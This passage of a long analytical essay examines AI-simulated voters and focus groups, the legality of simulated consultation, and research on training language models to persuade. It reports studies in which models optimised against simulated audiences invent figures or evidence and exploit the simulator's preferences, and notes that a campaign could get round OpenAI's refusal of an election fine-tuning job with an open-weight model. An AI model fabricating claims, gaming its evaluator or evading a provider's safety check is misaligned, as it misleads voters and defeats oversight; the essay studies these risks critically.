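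In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) propose rules for simulated focus groups. In a real focus group, six to ten people discuss a subject while a researcher watches. Novelli and colleagues think a party needs real people to learn how voters come to see an issue, for example whether they regard a road charge as a health measure or as a tax on work. This is because views form during the conversation, through hesitation, embarrassment and pressure from others. They would allow a party to use a simulation if it only wants to compare messages, under conditions that become stricter as the consequences of mistakes become more serious.

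| What the party wants to do | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Learn how voters form and justify their views | A human focus group, with AI only assisting |
| Narrow down messages in internal discussion | Personas played by a language model, even without real data |
| Make limited, reversible decisions, such as scheduling | A simulation based on real data, preferably adjusted after a quick check with people |
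| Buy advertising or target voters | A simulation adjusted with people's answers, then human groups or experiments before launch |

They illustrate the rules with an invented campaign that has three messages. The first does best in the simulation, so the party tests it on real swing voters, who prefer the second and distrust the first for reasons that did not appear in the simulation. The party then simulates an opponent's attacks on the second message, improves its answer on costs, and tests the revised message on people again before buying advertisements.

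This is sensible advice, but the rules cover the data that goes into a simulator, not how well it predicts. The Columbia researchers found that more data about each person does not guarantee better predictions. A party would be better protected by a rule that simulators be tested on recent messages whose effects the party has measured.

### The voters who go missing

Novelli and colleagues worry most that simulations will under-represent voters with unusual views, because simulated participants tend towards moderate and typical ones. In one experiment they cite, simulated discussions soon became repetitive and produced few new points. Novelli adds in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) that outliers matter in politics because they influence other people and can shift opinion.

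A small calculation shows what a party could lose. Suppose 5% of residents are home carers who drive between patients all day and would pay more under the road charge than they could afford. A focus group of eight randomly chosen residents has a 34% chance of including at least one of them:

$$1 - 0.95^{8} \approx 0.34$$

With four groups, the chance is 81%. One carer who describes a working day could change how everyone else in the room sees the policy. A simulator that gives each persona the most typical answer for its age and income could run a thousand groups without the problem coming up. An analyst could add a home carer to the personas, but would first have to think of home carers.

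Voters whose opinions don't fit together neatly are another difficulty. Natalie Jackson, a vice-president at the polling firm GQR Insights, gave Silver Bulletin the example of people in Arizona and Nevada who voted for both Donald Trump and wider access to abortion in 2024. Simulated voters can also be too nice. Hagner had heard that in early experiments they could not be made as racist, sexist or negative as real respondents. A campaign that tested a minority candidate on them might badly underestimate the hostility the candidate would face.

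Frequent use could make these mistakes harder to notice. Novelli and colleagues expect strategists near an election to choose simulations, which take hours, over research with real people, which takes weeks. After a few campaigns, a party may have nobody left who can tell polite agreement in a focus group from real enthusiasm. They base this argument on general research on automation, without data on parties, and concede that a small party that never ran focus groups may gain more than it loses.

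Simulations are also cheap to repeat. Party factions already leak focus-group findings selectively, and Novelli and colleagues expect some to keep commissioning simulations until one supports them. Reordering the facts in a prompt may be enough to get that result. They recommend that a party separate the people who order a simulation from those who interpret it, and let others in the party demand a human focus group. They would also forbid parties to use simulation to design attacks for a rival's voters, discourage groups from voting or refine disinformation, though they acknowledge that these bans would need enforcement.

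### The Axios poll of nobody

In March 2026 the American news site Axios reported that "a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses". The finding came from Aaru, which had simulated the respondents rather than surveying people. The article did not at first disclose this, and several pollsters and commentators objected when it became known.

The finding that most people trust their doctors was hardly surprising and may well have been true, but readers were misled about where it came from. Such a statement normally means that somebody asked people, and that they could have answered differently. According to Silver Bulletin, Aaru's methodology statement did not help much because it dwelt on the weaknesses of ordinary polls and barely explained how the company's own model worked.

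Aaru's record also gives little reason to trust its figures. Its forecast for the 2024 presidential election put Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, all of which she lost. Silver Bulletin's forecast was also close to a coin toss, so the miss is stronger evidence against Aaru's claim to beat the polls than against its competence. Aaru's co-founder Cameron Fink said afterwards that the results were "within margin of error", but a margin of error covers only the error from random sampling, and Aaru had not sampled anyone.

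Mixing simulated and real respondents can mislead readers in the same way. Around the time of the Axios article, the Public Sentiment Institute, a firm, added 114 AI agents to a sample of 373 people. Almost a quarter of its respondents were simulated. If their answers were 20 points too favourable to a candidate, the published figure would be nearly five points too high. The firm could have used the 373 real answers for statistical calibration instead. Even Warner did not think the firm's approach was easy to defend.

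Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas she worries that politicians will learn what the public thinks from AI and then reflect it back to the public. People take cues from what they believe others think. If newspapers report a simulated finding that most residents accept a road charge, some opponents may decide that objecting is pointless, and a later poll of real people could seem to confirm the simulation. Published simulated figures may also end up in the training data of later models. Clearly labeling every such figure would reduce both risks with almost no effort.

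### Being predicted and being heard

Supporters of simulation in government compare it with current practice, which often involves no contact with the public. Key describes how British governments leak parts of a budget to see who complains, and then appear to reverse policies they never announced. A simulation could give ministers early warning of objections without the leak. James He, co-founder of the simulation company Artificial Societies, hopes policymakers will consult simulated societies on decisions that affect hundreds of millions of people, though he thinks they should talk to the people as well.

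Supporters also hope to include people who rarely answer surveys, such as young men, recent immigrants and people who work nights. This would be valuable if it worked, because those who respond to official consultations tend to have time, confidence and strong opinions. But night workers are missing from much of the data that models learn from, for the same reasons that they are missing from surveys. Nate Silver, who founded Silver Bulletin, uses the example of young Black men who voted for Trump. He argues that a model might estimate their views reasonably well from past patterns but would not detect a change in those views. He concludes that cheap modelling makes it more valuable to interview such people.

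Even perfect predictions would leave a deeper disagreement about legitimacy. Shane Pereira and Elvin Xing, researchers at Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, imagine a government telling citizens that it did not ask for their views but that a model predicts what they would probably say. Many citizens would doubt that anyone had heard them. eWEEK similarly argues that decisions often gain legitimacy by giving a voice to the people most affected, which is different from representing everyone in proportion.

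Measuring public opinion is only a small part of what consultation is for, and consultations do it badly. If 3,000 people write to oppose a road charge, the council still does not know whether most residents oppose it. A good simulation might tell it more, and a good poll almost certainly would. But in a consultation, a resident can also point out that the boundary of the charging zone separates a clinic from half its patients, reject the question as the council has framed it, or change their mind after reading the evidence. The council then has to deal with the objection, and if it doesn't, the resident may be able to take it to court. A simulated resident might mention the clinic too, but the council would not be obliged to respond.

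### What consultation law requires

English law puts this right to a response into practice for some decisions. Public bodies have no general duty to consult, but they must do so when an Act of Parliament requires it, when they have promised to consult or have regularly consulted in the past, and occasionally when deciding without consultation would be plainly unfair. Courts judge these consultations by four tests known as the Gunning principles, after a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. The body must consult while its plans are still open to change, give people enough information to respond intelligently, allow them enough time, and conscientiously consider what they say.

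A simulation cannot meet these tests, because each concerns how the body treats real people. In *Moseley v Haringey*, a 2014 case about cuts to help with council tax for poorer residents, the Supreme Court found Haringey's consultation unlawful because the council had not told people about alternatives, such as raising the tax or using its reserves. Lord Wilson wrote that consultation can lead to better decisions, spares people a sense of injustice and reflects a democratic principle. A simulator might contribute to better decisions, but it does not serve the other two purposes, because the claimants who lose money have still not been asked.

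In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs most federal regulations. An agency must normally publish its proposal, let "interested persons" submit written views, and consider them before making the rule. Courts also expect it to answer significant comments, so a prediction that 80% of Americans support a rule would not excuse it from answering a serious objection from one company or campaigner. The Act has many exceptions, including urgent cases and statements of policy, and it does not bind cities or states, which have their own laws on hearings and public comment.

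Neither country's law prevents officials from running simulations before they consult. The council could use one to find confusing sentences in its leaflet or to look for groups it had forgotten. Its position would be weaker if it used thousands of simulated reactions to settle every detail of the charge before inviting comments, since opponents could argue that its plans were no longer open to change. It also could not dismiss the home carers' objection on the grounds that a simulator had predicted few people would share it.

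If the council relied on the simulation to justify the charge, it might have to let opponents examine the simulation. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that NICE, the body that decides which treatments the health service in England should fund, had treated the drug company Eisai unfairly. NICE had used a computer model to judge whether an Alzheimer's drug was worth its price, and had given Eisai a version that it could read but not run, so the company could not test the model by changing its assumptions. American courts likewise expect agencies to disclose important technical data behind a rule so that people can criticise the data. Judges would not have to apply the same reasoning to a simulated public, but a drivers' group could make a strong case that they should. If the judges agreed, the council would need a supplier willing to let opponents rewrite the personas, reorder the prompts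 and see whether the simulation still showed support for the charge.

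## Training campaign messages on simulated voters

A party that asks simulated voters which of two leaflets they prefer can use the answers to train the model that writes the leaflets. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried this kind of training with campaign statements, sales pitches and social media posts. In the election task, the trained models won more simulated votes, but they also made up more figures and used more populist language. The title alludes to an essay by Scott Alexander in which Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone give up something they value.

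### How the writer learns from votes

El and Zou trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model received the biography of a real candidate for the US Congress and wrote two versions of a one-paragraph campaign speech. El and Zou prompted the models to be as compelling as possible while staying faithful to the biography.

The voters were 20 personas played by gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each persona read both versions as if they came from rival candidates, wrote down some thoughts and chose one. The personas came from *PRODIGy* (2023), a data set built from film scripts. El and Zou give as examples Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*, and there is no reason to expect a group of such characters to vote like any real electorate.

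The simpler training method is rejection fine-tuning. It keeps the version that most personas preferred, discards the other, and trains the writer to imitate the winners. If $a$ is a biography, $m_y$ is the winning text (including the notes the model wrote while planning it) and $\pi_\theta(m_y \mid a)$ is the probability that the writer would produce that text, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(m_y \mid a)\right]$$

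Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make this number smaller, so texts like the winners become more likely. The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what all 20 personas thought of the two versions. A vote shows only which speech won, but the thoughts may also show that a voter liked the opening and found the ending vague.

This training could teach the writer to include falsehoods. The personas choose between the speeches without seeing the biography, so an invented figure can win votes because they can't tell it is invented. If the speech wins, the writer learns to imitate all of it, including the figure. Real voters often can't check a speech either, but journalists and opponents can.

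A campaign could afford this kind of training, since one run took an hour or two on a single graphics processor. El and Zou also tried to train gpt-4o-mini as a writer, but OpenAI's system rejected the election training job as unsafe. A campaign could avoid that check by using an open-weight model.

### The election results

El and Zou tested each trained writer against its untrained version on 1,024 new candidates. They then used GPT-4o to check every speech for disinformation and populist language.

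| Writer | Share of contests won against untrained version | Disinformation | Populist language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 5.70% | 26.69% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 6.97% | 30.01% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 7.23% | 29.87% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 5.08% | 23.02% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 6.41% | 24.45% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 6.41% | 24.97% |

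The paper's abstract reports that a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but these figures come from different models and training methods. The 4.9% gain is from Llama trained with text feedback, while both increases are from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, whose vote share rose by only 2.4 points. The increases are also relative. In absolute terms, disinformation rose by 1.3 percentage points and populist rhetoric by 3.3.

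"Disinformation" here means any number or quantitative claim that GPT-4o flagged as missing from the prompt. Suppose a candidate is campaigning against an £8 daily road charge, and the prompt gives only the daily price. A speech warning that the charge will cost commuters £2,000 a year would count as disinformation, although 250 working days at £8 do come to £2,000. A false claim that the council secretly plans to extend the charge to every village would not count, because it contains no number. The measure of populism is based on phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which plenty of human speechwriters use.

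The rise in disinformation, about 13 more speeches out of 1,024, could easily be chance. Treating the two sets of speeches as independent samples gives the 1.3-point rise a margin of error of about 2.1 points, and the 3.3-point rise in populist language a margin of about 3.9. El and Zou report smaller uncertainties, but these come from running the GPT-4o check three times, so they don't cover chance variation in the speeches a model writes.

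That luck seems to matter. El and Zou repeated the whole experiment with a different simulated audience, which can't affect an untrained model. Yet untrained Llama used populist language in 23.0% of its speeches the first time and 20.9% the second. This difference of 2.1 percentage points is larger than the effect of training Llama with either method in the main experiment.

El and Zou used five measures of harm across their three tasks, and tested two models with two training methods. Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, an overall pattern that is more convincing than any single figure. The largest rise was in Qwen's social media posts, where text feedback increased disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79%. Both exceptions were in Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.78% to 6.64% with rejection fine-tuning and to 5.53% with text feedback.

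The pattern was weaker with the second audience, whose personas had a randomly drawn age, sex, education level, income and urban or rural home. Harm rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons, and election disinformation did not change on average. But the writers gained more votes from this audience than from the film characters (6.0 points against 4.0 with text feedback), so a writer can get better at winning simulated votes without inventing more numbers. Populist language rose in every comparison with both audiences, so that result is probably real.

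Neither audience had a stated party affiliation, which is odd for an election. Adding party affiliations might make the speeches more inflammatory. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) found that giving six open-weight models partisan personas made their endorsements of political messages more polarised, particularly when the messages used persuasion techniques.

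El and Zou mostly tested a trained writer against an untrained one, although they describe their results as a race to the bottom. If both candidates used equally well-trained writers, the vote gains would largely cancel out and the populist language would remain. That outcome would be the clearest case of the bargain in the paper's title, but the prediction rests more on reasoning about competition than on the experiment's measurements.

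### Persuading people or exploiting the simulator

All the votes in the election task came from gpt-4o-mini, so the writer may have learned to win that model's votes rather than to persuade people. El and Zou checked this only for sales. They showed 38 people 49 pairs of product descriptions, one by untrained Llama and one by Llama trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 answers, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% among simulated customers.

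The two figures are remarkably close, but the human one is less certain than it looks. El and Zou's significance test treats the 925 answers as independent. In fact, about 19 people judged each pair, and if one description is clearly better, most of them will choose it. If answers about the same pair have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth only about

$$\frac{925}{1 + 17.9\,\rho}$$

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.1 that is about 330, and the result is still statistically significant. With 0.2 it is about 200, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold.

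The test also doesn't show that misleading descriptions sell better. GPT-4o flagged misrepresentation in only 2.6% of the trained Llama's product descriptions, so the 49 that people read probably included one or two misleading ones at most. People must have preferred the rest for some other reason, such as livelier wording.

Nobody has run the same test on the campaign speeches, and there are good reasons to expect part of their gain to disappear with real voters. A simulated audience's score for a message, $\hat{s}$, is the message's real persuasiveness $s$ plus the simulator's error $e$. As with the search in *PolicySim*, choosing high scores partly means choosing large errors. If $s$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed, and we measure both from their averages, the real advantage to expect from a message that scores $\hat{s}$ is

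$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid \hat{s}] = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}\;\hat{s}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of real persuasiveness and of the error. If the two are equal, half of the simulated advantage is real. If the error varies three times as much, a quarter is.

That formula applies to a campaign choosing among existing leaflets. Training is riskier because it changes the writer's style. If the simulator overrates some kind of text, the writer will produce more and more of it, including text unlike any the simulator has been checked on.

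The simulator in this experiment does seem to make large errors. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used posts from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and publicly mark the replies that change their mind. For each post, they showed eight models a successful and an unsuccessful reply separately, and asked whether each would change the writer's view. Gpt-4o-mini agreed least with the real outcomes, scoring 0.079 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. GPT-5.5, the best model, was right about 59% of the time. Predicting whether one stranger will change their mind is hard for anyone, so a model could do badly at this and still predict averages fairly well. But the models' errors followed a pattern. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in something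 new and sounded confident. The models more often predicted success for replies that stayed close to the original post, and they gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to credentials.

Models also prefer text written by models. Laurito and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, had models choose between product descriptions written by people and by language models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis, reports that five models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The reanalysis, by the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, did not detect any additional preference by a model for its own writing. El and Zou acknowledge that their audience may simply have favoured text in its own style.

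Testing messages on a second model may not reveal the problem, because both models may share the same preferences and make the same mistake. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a very small Llama to persuade a simulated listener and found that it also became better at persuading other models. This rules out a trick that works on only one model, but the Llama could still have learned one that works on language models in general.

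Training on simulated people can fail to produce an assistant that real people prefer. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained chat assistants in conversation with different simulated users and then tested them on 283 people. One assistant was trained with a model that had only been told to play a user. Its scores with that model kept rising, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time. Using a larger model to play the user did not help. When the simulated user was instead a model fine-tuned on real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant 58.1% of the time. These assistants were trained to help users rather than persuade them, but El and Zou's simulated voters were also models that had only been told to play a part. The first assistant did much worse when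 paired with the fine-tuned simulated user, which suggests that a campaign might catch this problem by testing its writer on a second simulator built from human data before paying for a test on voters.

The trained model's speeches are slightly less honest and noticeably more populist, and they contain invented figures, whether or not they persuade real voters. They can win a party votes if the model has learned to persuade people, but the party gains little or nothing if the model has only learned what works on gpt-4o-mini. The party may not find out, because its results with simulated voters will keep improving. A government that trained its road-charge leaflet this way could end up with 70% support among simulated residents and no change in support among real ones.

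El and Zou point out that the difference would disappear if shoppers let AI assistants choose products for them, because a sales pitch that exploits a model's preferences would then increase real sales.

### Training for persuasion with real people

The best evidence on whether persuasion and accuracy conflict comes from experiments with real people. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults and checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims.

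One of their training methods resembles rejection fine-tuning, except that real people picked the winners. The researchers trained open-weight Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This made no significant difference to persuasion (0.26 points on a 100-point scale), but the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 points. El and Zou's models, by contrast, won more simulated votes and invented more figures. Many of the training conversations may have come from stronger models, in which case the Llama models would have learned to be accurate by copying them.

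The other method did produce a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind, in effect building a simulated audience from real people's reactions. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o chose one. With the Llama models, the method raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

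Accuracy fell further in other comparisons. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average conversation contained fewer than six, of which 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive combination therefore made six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one.

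The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion increased with the number of claims, whether true or false, and a model that has to produce 20 relevant facts will probably get more of them wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people were easier to persuade of true claims than false ones, though the difference was not significant when the persuader was a language model.

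Simulated audiences may be easier to fool than real ones. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models prosecute cases from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The models were rewarded for moving a simulated juror towards conviction. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count the claims a model invented. When the juror initially put the chance of guilt at only 10%, the prosecutor made up about one claim per case before training and more than six afterwards. Inventing evidence was among the tactics most strongly associated with a change in the juror's mind.

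The tasks are too different from the British experiments to compare directly. But if simulated audiences reward invented facts more than people do, some of the dishonesty that El and Zou found comes from the simulator, and training on real people's reactions would produce less of it.

El and Zou's prompt had asked for faithfulness. Wei and colleagues also tried instructions, and found that telling the prosecutor which tactics were unacceptable helped at first, but the effect faded as training went on. Subtracting points for each unacceptable tactic worked better. It cut the number of these tactics by more than half, but made the prosecutor somewhat less persuasive.

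The benefits of persuasion training depend on the model's starting point. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Fine-tuning a small Llama on persuasive arguments increased the change in readers' attitudes by a Cohen's *d* of 0.30, far more than the comparable step in the British study. But this Llama had just been trained on conspiracy websites, so it may have had more room to improve. Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added almost nothing.

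Adding facts does not always make a message more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), chatbots changed more people's views than real campaign advertisements did. A prompt to argue with information reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 percentage points to 13 but slightly increased Claude Sonnet 4's.

### From a conversation to a leaflet

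Most of these experiments used conversations, in which a model can write far more text than a person, and this seems to be its main advantage. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points. When they limited the AI to human typing speed and about 50 words per message, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A leaflet or a one-paragraph speech is similarly short, so training would probably improve it less than it would a chatbot, and would be less likely to fill it with doubtful facts.

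Campaigns also have to get people's attention, whereas each of El and Zou's voters read both speeches and had to choose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much this matters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For some, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against their view on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

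In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points. They differ mainly because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the first group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. A simulated vote in which everyone reads the leaflet is closer to the open conversation, so a council that relied on it would probably greatly overestimate the effect of a leaflet that most residents will barely glance at.

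## Using a simulator to get round public resistance

In August 2025 The Intercept reported on a document in which US Special Operations Command sought software to write propaganda for foreign audiences and simulate how they would receive it. The command wanted "comprehensive models of entire societies" so that planners could test campaigns before running them. It also wanted help to "suppress dissenting arguments". A planner who uses a simulator this way treats opposition as an obstacle, and a government could do the same with its own citizens.

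### What the command wanted and what exists

The document lists technology that the command hoped to buy within five to seven years, so it shows intent but gives little evidence of what the command can do. A month earlier, RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025) had listed message testing among the tasks that military planners foresaw for AI. But it found little investment and no department-wide plan for using generative AI in influence work. The Sociable's *Pentagon looks to acquire generative AI for influence activities* (2025) quotes the full RAND report, which presents a chatbot that stands in for a target audience only as an idea.

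AI-written propaganda already exists. *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America* (Biddle, 2026) describes La Tilde, a news site that mixes personal finance tips with praise for American military operations. A language model appears to have written at least some of the site. A defence official told Biddle that it belongs to the special operations headquarters for Latin America. To learn that the US government funds the site, readers have to follow a small link at the bottom of the page.

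People tested messages on stand-in audiences before language models existed. In 2015, US Army specialists were preparing messages to turn the people of Iraq's Anbar Province against Islamic State but had no residents to test them on. They recruited the closest substitutes they could find, starting with Iraqi Sunni expatriates from Anbar and then extending the search to Arabic speakers who had worked in Iraq. The wargame designer who describes this in START's *Modelling audience populations* thought the results were helpful but admits that "we winged it".

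The closest published work to the command's request comes from Aptima, an American company that does defence research. Volkova, in *Culturally Aligned Validated Population Simulation for Credible Deterrence in the Information Environment*, describes a system that lets planners show messages to simulated individuals and communities before releasing them. The team trains models on posts that a particular community has accepted, so that the simulated people resemble that community. On data about the war in Ukraine, this method brought the simulated posts closer to real ones than ordinary fine-tuning did. Volkova says the method also produces realistic populations for the Philippines, China and Taiwan, but gives no test results for them.

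A simulated Telegram user can write like a real one and still react differently to a message. Li and Ji saw this in their climate experiment, where the prompt that gave the most realistic answers usually made the predictions of effects less accurate. Volkova is more cautious in an interview with Military.com, *Cognitive Warfare and the Modeling of Human Behavior*, where she calls validation "totally understudied" and says language models are not enough on their own. Another Aptima paper, *Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025), tests whether models can recognise 23 persuasion techniques in synthetic texts. That ability could help defenders, but the test doesn't measure whether anyone would believe the texts.

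Academics who build simulators are more open about this limit. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulate influence campaigns on a social network with up to 100,000 agents. They run the network with and without the campaign and compare how far opinions move. This gives researchers a complete record of a coordinated campaign, which real platforms rarely share. However, the researchers set in advance how much a given reaction to a post can change a simulated person's opinion, and they state that the result "does not estimate real-world persuasion".

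Olejnik and colleagues built their simulator for defence, but Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that offensive and defensive uses of such AI are closely linked.

Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* reports that researchers at Vanderbilt University examined leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy and found that it had profiled at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. GoLaxy denied the findings and told The New York Times that its products rely mainly on open data and that it does not specially collect data on US officials. Goldstein and Benson have since published the archive in *The GoLaxy Documents*, so others can check their reading of it. A profile of a legislator could be used to build a digital twin, like Clotworthy's stand-in brain for Mao, but the profiles don't show that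 anyone has built one or that it would predict anything.

It is also unclear how much any of this changes minds. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, notes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but their effect on public opinion remains in question. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser, told The Intercept that planners who know little about a country may rely on an AI that tells them what they want to hear. A simulated population could make that worse, because the planner would see thousands of apparently independent people agreeing.

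### Oversight that depends on who the audience is

American law and Pentagon policy generally forbid military propaganda aimed at Americans. A spokesman for the command told The Intercept that its online influence work follows these rules and that humans oversee its AI and make the decisions. RAND says a senior adviser to the defence secretary is responsible for limiting the risk that Americans see messages meant for foreigners. That risk is hard to eliminate on the internet.

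In *Channeling Augustus*, Yayboke argues for using AI agents in foreign influence work on similar terms. He would ban domestic use, require human control at several points and use simulation to foresee harm to civilians. Yayboke is also chief operating officer of an AI company, FilterLabs.AI, but his last suggestion is good regardless, because planners who simulate only whether a message works will not learn whom it hurts.

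Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had secretly spread distrust of a Chinese COVID-19 vaccine in Asia. If its planners had used a simulator to score messages by how much distrust they caused, the message that frightened the most people away from vaccination would have scored best.

These rules mainly protect people according to their nationality. They give a foreign audience little protection against deception, and they don't cover a civilian ministry that wants to avoid a fight over a domestic tax. Unlike a foreign propagandist, such a ministry can change the policy itself.

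### Manipulation, persuasion and concession

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone decides. This definition covers many cases, but a guilt trip can be manipulative even when its target sees what is happening. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) covers that case too, because it defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the manipulator's own standards for them. In this sense, an official who knows that tenants will pay for a levy, but hopes they will think landlords pay, is manipulating the tenants.

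The debate on nudging has produced a similar idea. Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) made the case for steering people's choices without forbidding any option or greatly changing its cost, for example by enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. Critics objected that nudges often work through inertia or inattention. Sunstein later proposed that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage people's capacity for reflection. By that standard, a calorie label, which gives people information to consider, is less manipulative than a pre-ticked donation box, which relies on their not thinking about the choice.

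A workable definition of manipulation in public policy is trying to win people's acceptance by hiding, or drawing attention away from, something that officials know would matter to those people. In manipulative policy design, officials do this through features of the policy itself, such as who receives the bill and when. They choose these features to keep the people who bear the cost from noticing it or organising against it.

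Honest persuasion also aims to win acceptance, but it does so by giving people reasons they can examine. If the council sends a leaflet explaining how the road charge will pay for buses, drivers have a reason to accept the charge, and they still have that reason after they learn why the council sent the leaflet.

A concession changes the policy to remove the cause of an objection. If home carers can't afford a charge of £8 a day and the council exempts them, their opposition falls because they no longer have to pay. If the council instead moves the £8 into a bill that the carers won't connect with the charge, their opposition may fall just as far, though they still pay as much. A simulator that reports only acceptance would then give both changes the same score.

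Some cases are less clear. Suppose the simulation predicts that plumbers would organise a petition but home carers, who work alone, would not, and the council exempts only the plumbers. It has met a real objection, but if the carers have the same objection, the council has responded to the plumbers' ability to cause trouble. It could check for this by asking whether it would have exempted a group that could not protest.

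Governments do design policies this way. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), Paul Pierson studied how Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher tried to cut popular benefits, and distinguished three strategies: obscuring a cut, dividing its opponents and compensating the losers. In 1980, Thatcher's government changed the formula for the basic state pension so that it rose with prices even when wages rose faster. Nobody's pension fell from one year to the next, so pensioners had no single event to protest, but over two decades the pension fell far behind wages. Compensation, by contrast, gives the losers something in return. The politicians Pierson studied had to work out for themselves which approach would provoke the least anger.

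### Three versions of a charge

Suppose the council gives its simulator three versions of the charge. The first is the open charge of £8 a day. Another costs the same but exempts home carers and patients travelling to a clinic.

The last version is a levy on businesses in the city centre, which pass it on through higher prices and rents. The leaflet says that drivers will pay nothing to enter the centre, which is true, but it doesn't mention that two thirds of residents will end up paying something.

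Net benefit means everything residents gain, such as faster journeys and cleaner air, minus everything they lose, on a scale where the open charge scores 100. The exemptions lower the score slightly because some exempt drivers keep driving. The levy pays for better buses but reduces traffic much less, because people see no charge when deciding whether to drive.

| Version | Net benefit | Predicted acceptance | Predicted acceptance once the payers know |
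|---|---|---|---|
| Open charge | 100 | 45% | 45% |
| Charge with exemptions | 90 | 55% | 55% |
| Business levy | 40 | 70% | 30% |

If the council tells the software to maximise acceptance, the software will select the business levy. Residents lose more than half the benefit they would have had from the charge with exemptions, and most of them don't know that they are paying. The council can end up with a policy that hides its cost without anyone there asking for one, because the levy was among the options and the software selected for acceptance.

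The last column comes from running the simulation again after telling the payers what they will pay. For the two charges nothing changes, because drivers already know. For the levy, acceptance among the two thirds who pay falls from 70% to 10%, while the others stay at 70%:

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 10\% + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 70\% = 30\%$$

So 40 of the levy's 70 points depended on people not knowing. If $A(p)$ is the acceptance of policy $p$ as the council presents it and $A_{\text{informed}}(p)$ is its acceptance once the payers know, the gap

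$$G(p) = A(p) - A_{\text{informed}}(p)$$

measures how much a policy's support depends on concealment.

A better objective would be to maximise net benefit among the versions that a majority would accept when informed. This selects the charge with exemptions. In this example, counting acceptance of each version as presented would give the same result. But if acceptance of the charge with exemptions were 48%, that rule would select the levy, the only version left above 50%, while the informed rule would reject all three. The council would then have to improve the charge, make a better case for it or give it up.

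### The publicity test and its limits

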